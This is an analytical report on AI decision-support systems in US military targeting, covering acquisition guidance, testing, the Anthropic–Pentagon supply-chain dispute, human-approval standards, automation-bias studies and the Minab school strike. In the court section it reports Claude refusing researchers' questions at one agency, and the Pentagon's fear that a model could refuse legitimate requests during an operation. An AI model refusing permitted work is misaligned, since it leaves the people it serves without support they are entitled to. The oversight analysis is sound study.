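Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether this procedure gives a team enough guidance to buy an AI system. They invented a program, took it through the official documents step by step, and noted where the documents lacked guidance the team needed. They chose this method, called Policy Scenario Analysis, because studying real programs would have taken years and required access to internal documents.

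The study's program, "Targeting AI", is an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) that merges images, radar and intercepted signals near the front line and recommends targets to a human operator. For comparison, the study took a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps. If the guidance documents are adequate for the flight planner but not for the targeting system, the problem probably comes from the AI rather than from vague documents in general. The study rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent in five areas.

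| Area | Rating for Targeting AI | What the guidance leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partial | Where the data came from, how good the labels must be, which version the team used |
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents that a team may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to its data, model and settings |
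| Monitoring and updates | Partial | How much performance may fall before the team must retrain the model or seek new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Which document must describe it, and who must check it before the team starts building |

For the flight planner, the guidance was generally sufficient in every area.

The Pentagon asks for human oversight in several policy documents. But Lugo and Davis found no fixed mechanism in the pathway's core instruction for checking before the Execution Phase that the design makes meaningful oversight technically possible. The team doesn't have to write an oversight plan or pass an oversight review. It could complete every required step with a screen that shows the operator a picture and a score but offers no way to open the evidence behind them.

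Weak traceability could leave investigators unable to tell whether a software bug, poisoned data or a compromised model caused a bad strike. Weak monitoring could let a team treat a retrained model as an ordinary software update and skip the tests it needs.

One author, who has experience in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, so nobody knows whether another expert would have agreed. The program is also invented. A partial rating describes only the documents, and a careful team can add its own checks. Still, the GAO's small survey of real projects found similar uncertainty about monitoring after deployment. The proposed remedy is a branch of the pathway for AI programs, with required records and predefined triggers for retraining or withdrawing a model. That seems worth doing even if some of the ratings are too harsh.

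### The assessment framework and the test office

In section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles, and the level of assessment must depend on the risk of the intended use. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to form the team, the framework is due a year later, and the team must finish assessing major systems by 1 January 2028.

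That last date is 22 months after the first strikes on Iran, and developers release new models many times a year. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing of targeting-related systems in the meantime.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. Maven easily qualifies, but a model that thirty analysts use to score suspects would not. Such a model might do far more harm than a popular tool for writing memos. Congress also set no minimum level of performance. Basumallik and colleagues partly sympathise, because a number written into law can soon be out of date, but they think the vague wording and long deadlines will make it hard for Congress to judge progress.

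President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, set a faster timetable, giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop standard test methods (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The White House reviews the methods before publication "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them.

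Meanwhile the Pentagon has been shrinking its most independent testing office. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to both Congress and the defence secretary on whether systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and the proposed two-thirds budget cut would come on top of that. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give the office more AI systems to test. If it can't do the work, more of the testing will fall to program offices and suppliers, who have schedules to meet and want their products to pass.

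Some Pentagon officials want to learn more from combat. In an October letter about Project Agincourt, an initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, its leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand, MeriTalk reports. The letter isn't about AI-DSS, but officials might be tempted to take the same approach there. Combat is realistic, but it is a poor way to measure false alarms because a mistaken strike can look like a success until somebody investigates.

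### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law permits.

This put him in conflict with Anthropic. The military had used Claude since 2024, and the company had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend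 to use Claude for either purpose, but it still wanted access for all lawful purposes. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides how the military may use Claude.

Neither of Anthropic's limits covered nominating targets when a human approved each strike. Several people familiar with US operations told Lyngaas that Claude helped flag potential targets in the Iran war. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits, Maven could still have produced the same target lists.

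The government acted against Anthropic on 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, and again on 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government normally reserves the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It relied on two separate statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

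The California case concerned a statute about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She called the record "slim" and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says this difference in wording is why the government could lose in California and win in Washington. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges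 weighing the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malicious intent.

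Much of that evidence was open to dispute. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had also abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

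Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of early December, no decision has been made public, and one designation remains blocked while the other remains in force.

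### NSPM-11 and the terms other laboratories accepted

While the courts were considering the designations, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. NSPM-11 directs the national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. One of those policies requires contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the agencies rely on.

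In his part of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, former National Security Agency AI official Vinh Nguyen reads this as a ban on changes without the government's knowledge and approval. On that reading, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can offer a fix but cannot, on its own, install it or switch the model off.

Other laboratories reached agreements with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its agreement at the end of February and published parts of it. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and the limits on autonomous weapons refer to existing law and policy, including Directive 3000.09. OpenAI kept some practical control by providing the models only through the cloud, running its own safety filters and involving employees with security clearances. After criticism, it added wording against the deliberate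 surveillance of Americans. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard. According to press reports in April, Google's contract states that its AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

Anthropic wanted its own limits to apply whatever the law permitted, whereas OpenAI mostly wrote existing rules into its contract. OpenAI argues that this holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood at signing, even if officials later relax them. That would be of some use, since Directive 3000.09 is due for a rewrite. But the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, so referring to it in a contract doesn't cover that software either. None of the published or reported terms would stop a military from using a language model to rank hundreds of targets for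 an officer to approve in a hurry.

### Should a supplier set limits at all?

Supporters of supplier limits can point out that the law specifies little. Commanders are responsible for targeting decisions and their consequences, but the law doesn't otherwise explicitly restrict where in the targeting process a force may use AI, as Lyngaas reports. A contract could set such a limit years before Congress or a treaty conference does.

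The maker also knows things about its model that the buyer doesn't, such as which dialects it mistranslates and when it tends to invent an answer. This knowledge is a strong argument for letting the maker set limits based on reliability. If its own tests show that the model misreads intercepted messages, the maker should be able to rule out that use. The knowledge is a weaker argument for limits based on ethics, because building a model doesn't give a company special authority on which wars or weapons are acceptable.

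Opponents of supplier limits object on democratic grounds. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, but they also can't easily judge officials who approve a new targeting doctrine in secret. Nguyen thinks Congress, which has not yet set limits, should do so. That would meet the democratic objection better than leaving the choice to a company or the Pentagon.

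A more practical objection is that a supplier often cannot see what a customer does on a classified network, so any ban on particular uses depends on the customer's honesty. The supplier could train the model to refuse forbidden requests, which would work without monitoring. But the model has only the text and data it receives, so it might refuse a legitimate request in an emergency, as the Pentagon told the court it feared.

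A rival can also take the business. By November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, was saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprints the remark from a CNBC interview. If only one laboratory insists on a limit, the Pentagon may therefore change suppliers without changing how it uses the model. But losing a supplier has drawbacks. In Nguyen and Horowitz's article on NSPM-11, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from giving up the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

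The appeals court has made it riskier for companies to insist on limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the supply-chain statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. Companies may also become more cautious about warning the Pentagon against uses their models handle badly, in case the warning looks like a restriction, though there is no evidence yet that this has happened.

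### Once the war has begun

One day before the war began, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but the military kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in Iran. The Pentagon set a deadline of 30 September, seven months after the order, for ending all work with the company. The models were therefore still in use during the heaviest bombing, despite the president's order and the supplier's objections.

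Replacing a model in wartime creates its own testing problem. The new model will make different mistakes, so officers who had learned when to distrust the old one have to start again. The supplier's general tests don't show how the new model handles intercepted messages in a particular dialect or how it behaves inside Maven, and the people who could find out are also under pressure to keep producing target lists.

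A force can still do useful testing during a war if it has prepared. It can keep a collection of verified cases and test every update on them before release. It can also have analysts check a random sample of each day's nominations against other sources, such as a human translator or a recent photograph. If the share of false nominations in one type of terrain passes a set figure, an authorized official suspends the model there. The force should choose that figure in peacetime, because a commander will find reasons to raise it during a campaign.

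At the pace of the first day in Iran, however, most of the weapons would have landed before analysts could finish checking even a modest sample. At that pace, civilians depend on the tests the force ran before the war and on the people who approve each target.

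## Human approval when there is too little time to check

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that having a person approve every strike may not be enough to keep people in control of AI targeting, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Officials usually cite this approval when critics question AI targeting, but it protects civilians only if the person who gives it knows enough to spot a mistake, has time to look for one and can say no. The three common standards of human involvement differ in how much of this they require.

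### Three standards of human involvement

Human approval is the standard that requires the least of the person. The attack cannot proceed without their approval, so they can always refuse, but the standard sets no minimum for what they must read or how long they must spend reading it. The officer who looked at a television van for eight seconds and approved the strike met the standard in full. Its main advantage is that auditors can easily check a log to see whether somebody approved.

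The standard in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires more knowledge but less control over each attack. Developers have to give trained operators a display they can understand and clear ways to switch functions on and off. But US officials told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. In their view, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without seeing each target. An AI-DSS does not have to meet even this flexible standard.

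The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that this control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the system and its setting, a chance to judge and intervene in time, and someone to hold accountable. Other definitions differ mainly on whether a person must approve each attack or may set limits on area and duration beforehand.

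| Standard | What the person must know | Time to decide | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Nothing specific | No minimum | Yes, for each attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Enough for the situation, as the force judges it | No minimum, and the judgment may come long before the attack | Not necessarily for each attack |
| Meaningful human control (Roff and Moyes) | How the system works, where it will operate and what result to expect | Enough for a timely judgment | Yes, through timely intervention |

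None of these standards sets a number of minutes for review, and none covers the reviewer's state in much detail. Research on civilian AI is more practical. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. An officer reviewing the two-hundredth nomination of a night shift may still have the means and the knowledge but be losing self-control and motivation.

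### Does approving every strike mean that humans decide?

The claim that humans decide because a human approves every strike leaves most of its argument unstated. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. A person authorises each strike before it happens.
2. That person has information that would reveal a mistaken nomination.
3. They have time to examine it.
4. They can refuse, and the strike then doesn't happen.
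5. Their answer depends on what they find, and they would not simply have agreed with whatever the software recommended.

Officials usually say only that a human approves every strike. This is a claim about procedure, and the Pentagon says it is true today. But it depends on what "approves" means, because an officer who approves forty targets with one click has, in a sense, approved every strike.

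Missing information is a harder problem than lack of time. Another hour of reading would not have helped Christo's commanders catch the bad translation, because nothing in the report could have exposed it.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that people need the authority to question or override recommendations, particularly when time is short. Formally, an officer can always refuse, but that authority can be hard to use. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes a written justification and a call to a superior, a tired officer will probably let doubtful cases through. A force could check for this by comparing how long approvals and refusals take and finding out what happens to officers who refuse often.

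Approval records can't show whether an officer's decision depends on the evidence. If officers approve 98 percent of nominations, the software may be very good or the officers may not be checking the evidence. The log would be the same in both cases. Mixing known false nominations into the stream would distinguish the two.

When the last officer approves a strike without checking it, a defender can more plausibly argue that humans decided earlier, when they chose the sensors, set the score threshold and wrote the rules of engagement. That is often true, and it matters for accountability. But the people who made those choices never saw the target, and the claim of human approval was meant to reassure the public that somebody had.

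### How many minutes each review gets

Simple arithmetic can test the premise about time. Suppose *n* reviewers are on duty for *H* hours and spend a share *u* of that time reviewing. They have to handle *N* nominations, with *k* separate reviews of each. Then:

minutes per review = 60*nHu* / (*Nk*)

These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real headquarters. If twenty reviewers are on duty at all times and spend 70 percent of their time reviewing, they have 20,160 minutes a day for reviews. A thousand nominations a day with three reviews each require 3,000 reviews, which leaves an average of 6.7 minutes per review. Keeping twenty reviewers on duty around the clock takes about sixty staff on eight-hour shifts.

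A review of 6.7 minutes is nearly five times as long as the 86 seconds that War on the Rocks calculated. But 6.7 minutes is an average, and reviews can be shorter at busy times. If half of the nominations arrive within four hours, there are 2.2 minutes for each review in that period.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and that a single review catches half of these errors, so 50 pass. If a second and third review each caught half of the errors that reached them, only 12 or 13 would remain. But this assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and reviewers who share the same data tend to miss the same things.

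Suppose 40 of the 100 errors come from an outdated map or a mistranslation that all the reviewers rely on, so none of them can catch these errors. The first reviewer catches 50 of the other 60. Even if the next two reviewers are equally good, about 40 errors remain. The two extra reviews remove about ten errors, and they cut the time for each review from 20 minutes to under seven.

The software's error rate may be higher than 10 percent. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The models have probably improved since, and an analyst may discard a mislabelled object before anyone nominates it as a target. Even so, well over one in ten of the targets that reach the approving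 officer in bad weather could be wrong.

### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

How many errors a review catches depends partly on how readily people defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

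Participants with the least background in AI had a predicted 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and dropped to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while people who know more learn its limits. That is plausible, but the differences are modest and few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake, since much of the advice was right.

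Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These rates are low partly because they include trials where the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3 percent of trials and the comparison group in 18.2 percent.

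This is direct evidence that future officers may resist bad advice better than civilians do, but the reason is less clear. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent, which is about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but AI background had no significant effect, which counts against the theory that AI education protects the cadets.

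Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted 516 trials, close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

Participants in both studies made up their own minds before they saw the advice. An officer who opens a finished nomination doesn't have that protection, and may also face a queue of other nominations and an impatient commander.

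People defer to AI advice far more when they have nothing to check it against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

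In a laboratory study with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where a robot's advice contradicted it. Their accuracy was 72.1 percent before the advice and fell to 53.8 percent when the advice contradicted them. In an online study with 423 people, participants reversed 67.3 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is below chance. The robot's introduction had included a warning that it could make mistakes. A machine that displayed its advice in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid.

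Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real targeting, and their participants weren't a military sample. The participants couldn't zoom in, ask for another picture or call anyone. But an officer with a picture, a score and eight seconds to decide is in a fairly similar position. The contrast with the cadets, who could check the aircraft against a guide, suggests that access to evidence matters a good deal, although the two tasks are too different to say how much.

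Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But these were self-reports, and people may not notice when they defer. The findings also may not apply to target nominations, which rarely look like moral advice. A nomination might label a truck as a launcher, and an officer may well believe that software is better than a person at recognising trucks.

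### What the Air Force trials measured

The US Air Force has been running experiments in Las Vegas, known as DASH, to test whether AI helps its staff plan attacks faster. For the second experiment, in 2025, seven teams spent two weeks building software to match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that these were about as accurate as people's.

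At that rate, the twenty reviewers in the worked example would have about eight seconds for each solution. They wouldn't need to review every solution, because a commander picks only one per problem, but a person or a machine has to narrow 300 options down to a few.

Major General Robert Claude gave a less flattering account of the same trial. He said that AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds while staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the AI plans would work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, along the lines of overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Both accounts can be true if the human plans were often flawed too.

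In the Air Force's third trial, the best AI tools took less than a minute and 97 percent of their plans were viable, whereas people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of theirs were, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The scenario was also complex, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) points out that Air Force training doesn't usually cover it. Henley calls the results initial and gives no sample size. Even so, the gap is large enough to weaken any assumption that slow human planning is safer.

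Approval is meant to catch bad plans, but these results cover only the speed and quality of plans, not how often an officer notices a bad one. Good software may make bad plans harder to notice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has just seen 97 good plans is likely to expect the next one to be good too.

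In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies so that one identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them and a third generated plans (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). If, for illustration, each tool were right 97 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right about 91 percent of the time. A force therefore has to test the whole chain as well as each tool.

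### The allegations about Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Israel's use of its risk-scoring system, Lavender, in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The six said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army knew from a sample check that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people.

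If these accounts are accurate, checking that the target was a man could hardly have worked, because a man whom the software had wrongly marked as a fighter would still pass. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to ask why the software had marked him.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the original story. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they write that the claim that reviews took only seconds was likely incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

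The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still spend 20 seconds on it during a busy week. Time-stamped approval logs would settle much of the dispute, but they are not public. If commanders knowingly accepted an error rate, that was a human decision, but it covered thousands of people at once.

Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, could in principle pass a formal legal review of new weapons. They see the problem mostly in how the army used the systems, and at what speed and scale, which a reviewer who examines only the software would miss.

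### What could make a hurried approval better

A force can also use the formula to calculate how many nominations its reviewers can handle. If each nomination needs three 15-minute reviews, the twenty reviewers can manage 448 a day. A cap at that level would drop more than half of the day's thousand nominations, including some launchers that move before anyone gets to them. Commanders would press for exemptions in urgent cases, and these can leave very little checking, as in Christo's three-minute emergency procedure. Commanders might also bundle a dozen buildings into one nomination, so the cap should count each place that a weapon will hit.

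Supporters of AI can reasonably respond to caps by pointing out that software frees staff from gathering data, so those staff can become reviewers. Adding twenty reviewers would double the cap to 896 while still allowing 15 minutes for each review.

A minimum review time, such as a ten-minute lock on the approve button, would still apply during a rush, when a daily cap does nothing to spread out the work. Three reviews in a row would delay the strike by at least half an hour, which may be too long for a launcher that moves every hour, though simultaneous reviews would cut the minimum delay to ten minutes. Air-defence crews facing incoming missiles couldn't use such a lock at all. Software could make the delay more useful by assembling the file beforehand, so that the officer spends the ten minutes judging the evidence instead of searching for it.

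The more serious weakness of relying on extra time is that an officer can spend ten minutes looking at a clear picture of the wrong building. The aircraft experiments also don't show how much extra time helps, because the researchers changed the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see at the same time.

Checking against a second independent source could catch the 40 errors that all three reviewers missed in the worked example. Kahn and colleagues note that the most effective designs against automation bias make people question outputs and verify them independently. Independent checking is also the slowest remedy. If a fresh drone pass takes 30 minutes and the force can spare five drones, it can check 240 targets a day.

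Independent review is hard to arrange. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found in experiments that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A reviewer who switches the software off may therefore still judge targets as the software would. A human translator who has never seen Christo's score would be a better choice. AI can also save time by finding the newest image and displaying its date, as long as it doesn't draw on the same outdated records. Reliance on old records reportedly contributed to the strike on a school in Minab.

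Forced explanation can mean that the software explains its recommendation or that the officer explains the approval. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations from software can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If the officer's explanation takes two minutes to write, it takes 30 percent of a 6.7-minute review. A language model could write it in seconds and leave the officer more time for the evidence, but an officer who signs a drafted explanation doesn't have to think of a reason. Air Force Times reports that Maven already drafts legal justifications for strikes.

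Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the software's advice. An officer would look at the image, record what it seems to show and only then see its label. This might add a minute, and it would restore the protection that the cadets had. The supporting evidence comes from a very different setting, since the experiment they cite was about planning healthy meals.

Triage by risk takes the least time overall. If the force spent ten of its 20,160 minutes on each of the 800 routine nominations, it would have about an hour for each of the 200 risky ones. The risky nominations would take longer to approve, but the routine ones could move faster than they do now.

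People also seem to dislike trying to check everything in too little time. Faas and colleagues gave each of twelve participants 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. Marking exams is very different from approving strikes, but the time per answer was close to the figure in the Lavender allegations.

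Triage depends on how the force defines risk. If only nominations with low confidence scores get a longer review, the errors that the software scores highest will get through. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Air Force Times. Safer criteria would be independent of the score: whether the target is a person, whether people live nearby, how old the map is, and whether the case rests on one machine translation. A random sample of the routine nominations should also get the full hour, because otherwise the force would not know how many errors they contain.

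The reply that AI frees time for hard cases is strongest here, because triage identifies the cases where operators can use that time. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the DASH experiments for the Air Force Research Laboratory, says a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

But a force can also use that time for more attacks. DefenseScoop reports that Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager in the May 2026 trial, told the Air Force that one tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour and that with the tool they completed five or six. His team had been asked to test speed, so this isn't surprising, but commanders at war will also be tempted to use the saved time for more attacks. If software halves the work in each review and the commander then doubles the number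 of nominations, the officer who approves them gains no time for the hard cases.

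## The duty to verify targets, tested by the Minab school strike

Under the law of war, an officer with eight seconds to decide and a planner with eight months must both take practicable steps to verify what they are about to attack. A United Nations inquiry concluded that US forces failed in this duty when they hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. According to press accounts, the US military's own investigation attributed the strike to an intelligence record that nobody had corrected in the years since.

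### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it. Boothby (2026), a former senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the rules relevant to Minab bind all three anyway.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* stresses this last phrase because it requires planners to know what a building is now. A barracks that has become a school is a civilian building. If planners doubt whether a school is civilian, they must presume that it is.

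Attackers must also take feasible precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military and choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians. How much is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A patrol under fire can do very little, while a staff planning the first day of a war its own side will start can do a great deal. Under Just Security's interpretation, the duty requires at least reasonably current data about the target.

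Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, applies only to attacks on lawful targets. It can't justify bombing a school that has no military use, because there is no military advantage to weigh against the harm. If it becomes apparent that a target is civilian, attackers must cancel or suspend the attack, which could mean diverting a missile in flight if they can.

Boothby thinks that by putting a school so close to the base, Iran clearly breached its duty as the defender to keep civilians away from military sites. Even if he is right, the attacker still has a duty to verify the target.

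In the US view, an attack on a civilian building can be lawful if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed it was military. Much of the legal argument about Minab is therefore about how thoroughly anyone had checked what the building was.

### Lawyers, no-strike lists and harm estimates

Military lawyers take part in US targeting at every level of command. A lawyer usually works from a file prepared by intelligence staff and considers whether the facts in it make the target lawful. If the file describes a naval building, a competent lawyer will probably approve the target. Just Security concludes that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the error at Minab. A lawyer can still ask how old the newest photograph in the file is, though that question doesn't require legal training.

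A no-strike list names places that a force must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, unless they lose their protection, for instance if enemy troops fire from them. Planners check their targets against the list, but this helps only if the protected place is listed at the right address. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The embassy had moved three years earlier, and George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets had its new location.

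Planners also estimate the civilian harm from each strike. In the US method, they first confirm what the target is. They then work out whether civilians are close enough for the weapon to hurt them, whether another weapon, angle or time of day would reduce the harm, and how many civilians would probably die. A mistake at the first step makes the later steps unreliable, as in Christo's case. Boothby wants the Minab inquiry to establish whether planners made such an estimate and whether it was accurate.

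All of these checks concern a particular strike, whereas the legal review of a weapon normally happens once, before the force adopts it. Reviewers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether its users can direct it at a specific target and whether it causes needless suffering. The Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can hit a chosen building from more than a thousand kilometres away, easily passes such a review, but it can still precisely hit a building that its users chose by mistake.

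If a state carries out a weapon review of an AI-DSS, the review could examine the software's error rates and whether its screens show how old the data is, but it could not establish whether one record among many thousands is still true. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that once a force builds an AI-DSS into its targeting, the duty to verify must also include measures to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. That would at least prevent a force from leaving the software's reliability to the supplier and the target's status to the lawyer.

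### Can software inform a proportionality judgment?

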